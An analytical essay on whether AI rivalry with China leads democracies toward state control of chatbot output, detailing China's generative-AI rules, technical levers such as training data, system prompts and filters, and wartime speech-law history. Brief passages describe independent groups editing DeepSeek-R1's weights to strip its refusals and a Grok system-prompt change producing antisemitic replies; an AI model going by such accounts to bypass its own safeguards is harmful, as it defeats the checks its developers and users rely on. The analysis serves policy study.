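# Does AI competition push democracies toward state control of information?

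## The claim and how to test it

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Many politicians, executives and journalists describe its development as a contest that one side must win, a description called the *race framing*. China also controls what AI products tell users more tightly than any other major AI power does. Its rules require companies to keep chatbots in line with "core socialist values", which in practice means the positions of the ruling Communist Party.

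Several democracies have gained some influence over AI output. The American government attaches political conditions to the models it buys, European regulators have criticised chatbots for their answers, and some countries ban Chinese systems. One explanation is that democracies, in trying to beat China in AI, are adopting its practice of *state control of information*. This term means government power to decide what people may publish, read or be told, whether by law, licence, purchase or pressure.

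Warnings about such a drift are much easier to find than arguments about its cause. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) wrote that democracies "are drifting toward precautionary, speech-restrictive approaches" just as China offers its own model to the world. Both work at The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University that had compared six major AI powers and ranked the United States as the most protective of speech and China as the least. They attribute the drift to culture wars and worry about disinformation, and treat China's campaign to export its rules mainly as an unfortunate coincidence.

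The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* warns more bluntly that Americans "may be stupid enough to copy part of" China's problem through state AI laws, and it treats the race as a reason to stop copying. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) treats the American order against "woke AI" and China's "core socialist values" standard as two cases of ideological imposition. That resemblance does not show that either rule caused the other.

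### Where a state can reach a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides the training into three stages. Developers first train the model on text mostly from the internet, which gives it its general abilities. They then fine-tune it on smaller collections for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. When they build a product around the model, they can add instructions, human review and filters.

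Each of these steps gives a government a point of control. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques developers use to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb will also stop it from discussing a massacre, because the techniques do not determine whose values they serve.

A state can intervene most deeply by changing the training data. Developers already delete duplicates, adult sites and low-quality pages, using keyword lists or automatic classifiers, and a state can order them to delete a political subject in the same way. It can also supply approved text, as the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, did with its "mainstream values corpus". This is expensive because the developer has to train the model again from scratch, but the model cannot provide information that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. A state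 can even influence training data without giving any AI company an order. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* which found that major models rate governments more favourably when users ask in the national language of a country with tight media control. State media fill much of the web in those languages, and developers abroad train on it.

Next, developers train the chatbot on preferred answers. People choose the answers they like better, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and they then adjust the chatbot to score well with that model. In some variants, a written set of principles replaces the human judges. Whoever picks the judges or writes the principles therefore has a large influence on the answers. A government can gain that influence by prescribing test questions, listing topics for *refusal* (the model declines to answer) or writing terms into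 a contract. This training changes the same numerical weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the original data already carried biases and omissions, so the training is not a removable layer over a neutral core (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). A government that orders a company to remove ideology from a model is therefore also choosing what to put into it.

The *system prompt*, a hidden block of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, is far easier to change, and an edit takes minutes. When Elon Musk set out in 2025 to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, the shifts apparently came from edits to this text. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. A company would naturally edit the system prompt to satisfy an official who has only made a phone call,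 and outsiders may never learn of the change.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's question or the model's answer and block what they catch. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

Real products combine these methods. According to Lin, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, is censored partly through its weights and partly through filters on the company's servers. Independent groups have retrained or edited the weights and removed many of the political refusals while keeping most of the model's ability. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can tell which of these methods produced a given answer, so state influence is hard to prove or rule out.

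A government can also ban a model outright, or allow it into the market only if the developer obeys its demands. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may then apply the strictest country's rules to all users, to avoid the cost of making regional versions.

### How AI became a race

The usual starting point is July 2017, when China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. DigiChina soon published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017). In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called the plan's goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 attention-grabbing. They noted that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily well before the government set any targets.

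American companies quickly saw how they could use this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what they did. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about Facebook's misuse of personal data that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors joined in. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in its AI spending and tighter controls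 on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad limits on chip exports to China in October 2022.

President Trump kept the race framing but reversed much of the policy. On his first day in office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his adviser David Sacks said that the release of DeepSeek-R1 that same day had proved Trump right. The White House's July plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". It also directs the government to contract only with developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias", according to a White House summary in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Four months earlier, Cochrane and Dorsey (2025), in *"Green Computing" and Woke AI Is a Gift to China*, had argued for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think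 tank, that beating China meant rejecting "woke AI in all its forms". Their argument links the race to a political condition on models, but that alone cannot settle which of the two was the motive.

By 2026 the leading laboratories were describing AI competition as a contest over values as much as capability. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. It prefers to describe a continuing contest over whether democracies or authoritarian regimes will "shape the values, rules, and norms" of the AI era. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, complains that China deliberately writes its values into AI while the United States leaves the matter to chance, and asks for a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI. Here the values framing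 comes closest to a case for state steering, but the proposed body would be advisory, modeled on George W. Bush's bioethics council, which had no power to tell companies what to publish.

### Who gains from the framing, and who disputes it

Transformer lists many beneficiaries. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million while their chief executives were warning about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on the race and then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found companies using the China argument against antitrust and privacy rules. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article discloses that Transformer's main funder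 also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

These parties wanted money, chip policy and lighter regulation. According to Transformer, none of them asked the state to decide what models may say. If the race produces such control, it does so against the wishes of many of the people who promote the race.

Critics of the race framing make two complaints, one about the facts and one about the framing's effects. The first is that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool its computing power to reach AGI quickly. On the second, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the framing rewards speed over safety and leads each side to read the other's precautions as threats. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School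 argues in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that talk of a race hides how alike the two countries are becoming, although his evidence is about surveillance and hardly touches speech. The factual complaint seems right about AGI but overstated if it means there is no rivalry, since the 2030 target and the chip controls are both real.

### The claim as a chain

The claim has four steps. First, framing AI competition as a race raises the stakes people see in AI. Second, the higher stakes justify new government powers. Third, officials apply those powers to what AI models produce. Fourth, the output changes. The claim needs all four steps to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent.

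There is decent evidence for the raised stakes, at least in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. In the same survey, 36 per cent thought China was ahead and 12 per cent thought the United States was. But in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as a risk to the American lead. Competition could still lead officials to increase state control of information without much support from voters.

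The step from stakes to government powers is shakier. The same stakes have justified export controls under one president and the removal of rules under the next, so they don't explain either policy very well. Many of the powers the race has produced, such as limits on chip sales, don't affect chatbots' answers. When a power does apply to a model's output, a company may comply by using a special system prompt for one government customer and leaving the public product unchanged, or its model may already meet the condition. Only tests of the models can show whether anything changed.

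Officials' motives also vary. They might copy China because its controls seem to give it an advantage (*emulation*), or they might only want to keep Chinese influence out. Rivalry can also produce *differentiation*, where a government loosens its control of information to show that its own system is better.

### Other explanations

Three other causes could produce the same rules even without an AI race. The most obvious is domestic partisan conflict. American conservatives object to what they see as progressive bias in AI models, and they had the same quarrel with social media companies. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama recall that when Meta relaxed its moderation rules in January 2025, a reporter asked Trump whether his threats against Zuckerberg were the reason, and Trump replied, "Probably."

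Another is the protection of children and victims. Ball and Hackemann cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty safeguards in chatbots, and even the R Street essay, which opposes most AI regulation, accepts that people use AI for fraud, extortion and stalking. Legislators could act on such cases even without a foreign rival.

Fear of election interference is harder to separate from rivalry, because the suspected interferer is often a foreign state. California, Minnesota and Texas have passed laws against political deepfakes (realistic forgeries of public figures), and the European Union worries about foreign manipulation of information. But a government can fear forged videos from abroad without caring who builds the best AI model. A law against such interference is evidence for the claim only if AI competition motivated the people who wrote it.

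These causes mix in practice. A rule proposed for partisan reasons may pass more easily if its preamble cites China, in which case the AI race helped it pass but wasn't the reason it was proposed.

### Eight questions

Five comparison questions measure how closely a rule resembles China's:

- Whom does it bind: everyone, all AI companies, or only those that sell to the government?
- Does it name viewpoints that a model must express or avoid?
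- Does it require *prior approval*, a state check before release?
- What is the penalty?
- Can courts overturn it?

Three cause questions ask whether the race produced it:

- What reasons did officials give?
- What event came just before it?
- Would the government probably have made the rule anyway?

Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own because, as Samm Sacks points out, mentioning China is an easy way to win support. The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is what would have happened without AI competition. The best evidence comes from drafts of the rules written before people described AI as a race, and from similar rules in places where nobody describes it that way.

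Suppose a democracy passes a Synthetic Video Act, which requires anyone who publishes realistic AI-generated video of a real person to attach a visible label. The media regulator can fine offenders, and they can appeal to the ordinary courts.

The act binds everyone, including private citizens, so it reaches at least as widely as a Chinese rule. It applies regardless of viewpoint, and a flattering fake needs the label as much as a cruel one. Nobody has to submit a video or a model for approval, and violators are fined but keep the right to operate. Courts can strike the act down, and they do use that power. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama report that a federal judge threw out California's law on political deepfakes, writing that the state "cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content". So on four of the five comparison questions, the act is far from China's model.

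The AI race probably did not cause this act, though one sentence in its explanatory notes mentioned keeping up with China. To explain the bill, the minister told parliament about a woman whose face had appeared in a fake pornographic clip and about a forged video of a candidate. The video had spread nine days before a regional vote, and the bill followed within two months. Two neighbouring countries whose leaders never speak of an AI race had already passed nearly the same law.

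In a different version of this example, the bill follows a week in which a Chinese video app topped the download charts, the minister defends it as a way to keep Beijing from controlling the story, no other country has anything similar, and the label goes only on videos that the regulator judges hostile to the national interest. The bill still covers synthetic video and carries the same fine, but it now singles out a viewpoint, and the answers to all three cause questions point to rivalry with China.

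## What China requires of AI models

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to filter the data the model learns from, test its answers, file the results with the government and let officials try the product. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which has applied since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies.

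The motive for these rules was political control at home. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that Beijing fears AI could threaten Communist Party rule but also wants its models to stay competitive. China had already censored its internet for decades, and the Measures extended the same bans to AI-generated text. A democracy that copied these rules to win the AI race would therefore be copying rules written for another purpose. That makes emulation a stranger choice, though still a possible one, since governments can misread a rival.

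### Who has to comply

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom, so they give a developer little guidance. The bans that follow are more informative. They cover content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Many democracies also outlaw incitement to terrorism or ethnic hatred. But the clause is an *ideological requirement*, a state condition on the political or moral views that a model may express or must avoid, because it protects the socialist system and the nation's image.

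The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to models that a university or company builds for research or for its own staff. They also cover foreign services, and the CAC can have one blocked if it breaks the rules. In the China chapter of the six-country comparison by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, describes a de facto ban on ChatGPT and most other foreign models. A foreign company can still enter the market by filing as Chinese companies do. Apple has done so for its AI features, and in November 2026 it extended the filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026).

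### Cleaning the training data

Article 7 of the Measures requires lawful data sources, respect for copyright and consent for personal information. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets the detailed thresholds and took effect on 1 November 2025. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern violations of core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

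Before collecting data from a website or dataset, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. It must sample again after collection and apply the same threshold. A foreign news site that often criticises the party could fail this check, which would also exclude its weather and sports pages.

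The company must next filter everything that remains, using keywords, automatic classifiers or human checks. The standard's reference methods suggest that people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type and find 96 per cent clean, and that software check at least a tenth of the data and find 98 per cent clean. Companies that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Foreign data includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so it covers most Chinese-language text from outside the mainland's censorship.

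The company then hires people to label examples for fine-tuning. A reviewer has to approve every safety label, which teaches the model what to avoid, but only has to check samples from each batch of labels that teach the model a skill.

### The test questions

Under the standard's reference methods, a company keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them on politics or discrimination.

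To test the model, the company draws at least 1,000 questions and has people judge the answers, then draws at least 1,000 questions and has software judge the answers. In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The body of the standard sets this rate, while the refusal rates below come from an appendix included for reference.

To test refusals, the company writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and draws 300 from each. The model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the 300 it should refuse and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail, so the company has to teach it acceptable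 answers as well as when to refuse.

An obvious weakness of the tests is that they consist of plain questions and answers, and nobody has to try tricking the model. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, pointed this out about a 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

### Filing, or a licence by another name

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process as of spring 2024, based on accounts from Chinese lawyers who guide companies through it. A company usually starts with the algorithm registration that China already required for recommendation systems, which is largely a formality. Public-facing models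 then need a second, much harder filing, for which the company submits its self-assessment, user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list and test questions, and opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC.

Officials, or contractors working for them, then question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they question it again. The CAC doesn't publish its questions, but Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that they cover political topics and Xi Jinping.

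Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a specialist in Chinese technology law, wrote that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the lawyers' account supports Sheehan. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but its product may stay offline for a long time while it does.

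Zhang's description better fits a lighter route for apps that only call a model that has already completed the filing. These apps register with the local office. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* recorded 302 full filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024. By 31 October 2026, filings had roughly quadrupled to 1,245 and registrations had grown about ninefold to 955, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). Apps must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

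### After launch

The Measures treat the company as the producer of whatever its model writes. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It must also act against and report anyone who uses the service to break the law. The standard also requires companies to have staff monitor the service and to suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Even a model that runs offline on a phone must have a keyword filter and keep safety logs, which it can upload when the phone is back online.

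Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Article 21 refers most violations to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose penalties rose on 1 January 2026. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Users are at risk too. Ge Chen cites a judicial interpretation under which a defamatory post becomes a "serious" offence after more than 5,000 views or 500 shares, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

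### Why companies go further than the text

Companies do most of the daily censoring. They write the keyword lists and test questions, run the tests and employ the monitors. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Chinese internet has long worked this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat whose joke to a colleague about Xi's reference to "immortality" never arrived.

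The rules are also vague. Ge Chen writes that officials read terms such as "public order" and "social morality" broadly, and "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any criticism. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, found that sample questions for testing models classify efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". A developer who sees that example will probably block many questions about Uyghurs that no law mentions.

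Companies also have reason to refuse too often, because a needless refusal annoys one user while a bad answer about Xi could get the service shut down. The 5 per cent limit on needless refusals is a real constraint, but the company writes the questions that measure it and can leave out doubtful topics. Provincial regulators often want more than the published minimum. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a technology firm that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. The limits on what a Chinese chatbot can say therefore depend partly on the state's rules and partly on the company's guess about what the state wants.

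### What the government added in 2025 and 2026

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden markers in the files. Platforms must check for the markers and label content they suspect is AI-generated even when the markers are missing. Ge Chen worries about the effect on anonymous and artistic work. Labelling is the part of China's system that most resembles rules in democracies, and on their own, similar labelling rules elsewhere are poor evidence that anyone copied China.

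China's rules for companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service, study and work tools are exempt if they don't do this, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026). Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment, according to Zhang and Cai's *In Force Today* (2026). Much of this would be familiar to Western legislators worried about teenagers, but the rules also restrict political content. Guo's *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists content that encourages suicide and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among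 the same prohibited activities.

The government offers companies state-approved training text. Article 6 of the Measures promotes public platforms for training data, and the *People's Daily* corpus is one product of that approach. So far, neither the Measures nor the standard requires companies to train on this text, although those that want to pass the data checks have a good reason to.

In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was considering a law on "Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress", which Wang says is meant to erase minority language rights. Article 4 of the AI rules bans any content that other laws prohibit, so each new speech offence also restricts chatbots, even if the law that creates it never mentions them.

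The government is also rewriting its general rules for internet services. The draft it reopened for comment in July 2026 puts all such services under party leadership and core socialist values, according to Yicai's *Regulator Again Seeks Comment on Internet Information Services Rules* (2026). The draft's separate section on AI would forbid companies from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision.

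### Truth, accuracy and objectivity

Some of the language in the Measures is not ideological. Article 7 requires companies to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. The American order against "woke AI" sets similar requirements for the models the government buys. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama quote its demand for "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

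The shared words prove little, because almost any government would choose them. It matters more who decides whether an answer is accurate. Under the Chinese standard, accurate output conforms to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and the party has great influence over what counts as mainstream in China. Companies must also exclude politically sensitive material, even if it is true. For example, an accurate account of the 1989 killings in Beijing would count against a dataset, even though it would add true information.

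### China's proposals for other countries

China has also proposed global rules for AI. Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 the government published a 13-point action plan and promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for a system centred on the United Nations and respect for national sovereignty. Wang observes that it mentions privacy but omits freedom of expression and access to information.

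These proposals are unlikely to spread Chinese controls to democracies. Governments that signed them would accept that each state regulates AI on its own territory, which suits Beijing, but a democracy could sign without changing anything at home. Wang's evidence about the models themselves is more worrying. Chinese models accounted for more than half of global use in February 2026, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. A Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Developers abroad who build on Chinese models can import the effects of Chinese censorship even if their governments adopt no Chinese rules.

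### Where the system is looser than it looks

Business products face lighter rules than public chatbots, although Bit Wise's sources said that regulators sometimes apply the stricter rules to tools meant only for companies. Some developers may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. Openly published models are not exempt if the public in China can use them as a service.

The standard is formally a recommendation. Its English translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese firms compete and release new models. Companies may also fake some of the paperwork, for instance by hiding their use of forbidden training data, because officials can question a chatbot much more easily than they can inspect the text it was trained on. Alibaba has openly asked for looser limits on data and offered more control over output in exchange.

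The pressure also changes over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: early enthusiasm, a crackdown from 2020, a looser phase from 2022 to help the economy, and an unsettled one since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. The Measures date from the looser phase, and the final text was milder than the first draft. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure might differ between companies, or for the same company three months later. But officials have been much less flexible about politics than about paperwork and cost, and chatbots are still not free to discuss Tiananmen.

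### China's answers to the five comparison questions

- **Whom does it bind?** Everyone who offers generative AI to the mainland public, and the people who use it. Research and internal use are outside the Measures.
- **Does it name viewpoints?** Yes. Models must uphold core socialist values and may not produce content that incites people against the socialist system or harms the nation's image.
- **Does it require prior approval?** For public chatbots it does in practice, even though the law speaks of filing. Apps built on a model that has completed the filing need only local registration.
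- **What is the penalty?** It runs from a warning to suspension of the service, with criminal charges possible.
- **Can courts overturn it?** Not in any way a company could rely on. Ge Chen writes that the courts answer to the party and that no Chinese judgment has ever applied the constitution's free-speech article.

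## How rivalry between states has changed speech law before

China wrote its AI rules to protect the Communist Party at home, so a democracy that ends up with similar rules must have had its own reason. Political scientists proposed several possible reasons long before chatbots existed, and we can check them against the two world wars and the Cold War.

### Why rivals might grow alike

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist who had studied the propaganda of the First World War, described in *The Garrison State* (1941) a society in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", hold the power that businessmen used to hold. He argued that bombing puts civilians in as much danger as troops, so the whole nation becomes a single war enterprise. In his account, the rulers worry constantly about morale, because workers can easily sabotage a modern factory economy and people who do thousands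 of different jobs come to see the world differently. The rulers rely first on propaganda and then on compulsion. Eventually they replace elections with plebiscites and allow only their own opinions in public, which ends the free exchange of facts. They also use war scares to keep people afraid and willing to go without consumer goods.

Lasswell described this as probable but "not inevitable". He noted that great powers had often given the military enormous authority in an emergency, but he didn't count those cases because the authority was temporary and the public never came to accept it as normal. A usable test is therefore how long the controls last after the emergency ends.

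Kenneth Waltz made a similar prediction for different reasons in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no world government protects states from one another, so each must look after itself, and those that do it badly suffer. In his theory, fear of falling behind leads states to copy whatever seems to work for the strongest, which is called emulation. For example, after Prussia defeated Austria and France, the other European powers copied its military staff system.

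Waltz's argument applies to speech only if officials believe that the rival's censorship helps it win. He wrote mainly about weapons, strategy and diplomatic habits, and a government could easily conclude that China does well in AI despite its censorship. In *The "Peer-Effect" in Counterterrorist Policies*, Neumayer, Plümper and Epifanio (2014) argue that governments tighten their counterterrorism laws when others do, but only within groups of countries that face a similar level of threat. If AI policy works the same way, a democracy is more likely to copy a speech rule from another democracy than from China.

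A third theory, *securitisation*, applies whether or not the threat is real. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader claims that something the public values, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and that this justifies acting outside the normal rules. Anyone can make such a claim, but it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The government can then take measures that it could not otherwise have justified.

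By that standard, a politician who calls AI a race that the country must win has only made the claim. Most voters in Swartz's survey preferred stricter regulation even at some risk to the American lead, so it is not clear that the public has accepted it. But the audience that matters may be smaller, since a president who wants a new contract term needs to persuade only some officials and perhaps a few members of Congress.

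### Why rivalry might loosen control

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) asks why the United States did not become the garrison state Lasswell feared. It examines how the country built its system for turning national resources into military power between 1945 and about 1961, covering how it raised money and soldiers and how it directed arms production, research and the industries that supported them. In each case, Friedberg writes, influential people backed a serious alternative that would have made the state more intrusive, but that alternative lost.

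Friedberg gives two reasons why the United States did not centralise power more during the Cold War. The separation of powers obstructed anyone who wanted to centralise, and widespread suspicion of government made "statist" a damaging label. Many of the country's highest officials shared that suspicion and restrained themselves. Friedberg thinks this restraint also helped to win the Cold War, because it preserved economic vitality and public support while the Soviet Union exhausted itself. Stephen Krasner had offered a rival explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government field a formidable military. Friedberg replies that other plausible responses to nuclear weapons would have required a far stronger state, and that the Soviet Union, with the same weapons, chose one of those.

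Domin (2002) found Friedberg's argument convincing in a review of the book, and it probably is for taxes and conscription. But Friedberg says he isn't mainly concerned with the Cold War's effects on law, education or culture. Many veto points help a system stop measures that need a vote and a budget, but controls on speech often need neither. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran its Counter Intelligence Program from 1956 to 1971, according to the first chapter of Darren Davis's book on civil liberties, published by the Russell Sage Foundation. The programme stopped members of groups such as the Black Panther Party and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference from exercising their rights of speech and association. A single agency did this in secret, in the years when Friedberg finds the state most restrained.

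Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) gives the best historical case of differentiation. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa, and Soviet propaganda used American segregation effectively. Diplomats reported the damage to Washington, which gave officials who wanted reform a foreign-policy argument for it. In its 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". Within an hour of the Court's 1954 ruling against segregation, the government's Voice of America was broadcasting the news abroad.

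But the same concern for the country's image made officials less tolerant of people who spoiled it. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticized American racism and sympathized with the Soviet Union, and he couldn't travel abroad until 1958. Dudziak also argues that the pressure for reform eased once foreign audiences had accepted a story of American progress, although discrimination continued. So a rival's criticism can push a democracy to fix the problems foreigners notice, but also to silence some of the people who draw attention to them.

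### The First World War

Congress declared war on Germany in April 1917. A week later President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information under a journalist, George Creel. The committee made posters and films and organised about 75,000 volunteers to give short patriotic speeches in cinemas. It also gave newspapers guidelines on what not to print. Compliance was voluntary, but editors knew the government had other powers it could use against them.

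The Espionage Act followed in June. It threatened up to twenty years in prison for anyone who made false statements to hinder the armed forces, encouraged disloyalty among the troops or obstructed recruitment. It also let the Post Office refuse to carry offending publications. Wilson had asked for direct power to censor the press, but the House of Representatives refused. In May 1918 Congress added the Sedition Act, which covered "disloyal" or "abusive" language about the government, the flag or the uniform.

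U.S. prosecutors charged about 2,000 people under the Espionage Act of 1917 and the Sedition Act of 1918, and convicted roughly half. Eugene Debs, the Socialist Party's leader, received a ten-year prison sentence for a speech in Ohio. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction in March 1919, four months after the fighting in World War I ended.

The government gave up these controls at very different speeds. Wilson closed the committee in August 1919. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in the winter of 1920–21, and President Warren Harding released Debs at Christmas 1921. The Supreme Court did not settle on the present rule until *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Under that rule, the state may punish advocacy only if it aims at immediate lawless action and is likely to produce it. The Espionage Act is still in force, and prosecutors now use it mainly against people who leak secrets.

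The American experience in the First World War looks like the first half of Lasswell's sequence, since worry about morale led to propaganda and then to compulsion. But at least the propaganda committee and the Sedition Act fail his test of permanence, because they did not last. The case is also poor evidence that states copy their rivals, since the secrecy clauses of the Espionage Act grew out of a 1911 American law that drew on the law of Britain, a friendly democracy.

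It's harder to say whether the war caused the restrictions on speech. Wilson had asked Congress for a law against disloyalty in December 1915, sixteen months before the country entered the war, and many of the defendants were socialists and radical trade unionists whom officials had disliked for years. Judging by the dates, I think existing domestic hostility determined who was targeted, while the war won the restrictions enough votes to pass.

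### The Smith Act and the arithmetic of high stakes

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Smith Act in June 1940, days after France surrendered to Germany. The act made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that did so. Its first major use, in 1941, was against a small Trotskyist party in Minneapolis. During the Cold War, the government used it against the larger American Communist Party. The Justice Department indicted the party's leaders in 1948, and a jury convicted eleven of them the next year.

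The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), during the Korean War. The main opinion adopted a test from Learned Hand, the appeals judge who had heard the case earlier. Courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil', discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech. In other words, a restriction is acceptable when

*probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the restriction.*

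Suppose a judge thinks a communist revolution would be a thousand times as bad as the loss of a certain right to speak. The judge should then allow the restriction if it has more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing a revolution. If the judge thinks a revolution would be a million times as bad, a one in a million chance is enough, and nobody has to show that a revolution has become more likely. This is how higher stakes lead to new powers, the second step in the claim about AI, and why describing AI as a contest for the future of civilisation could matter legally as well as politically.

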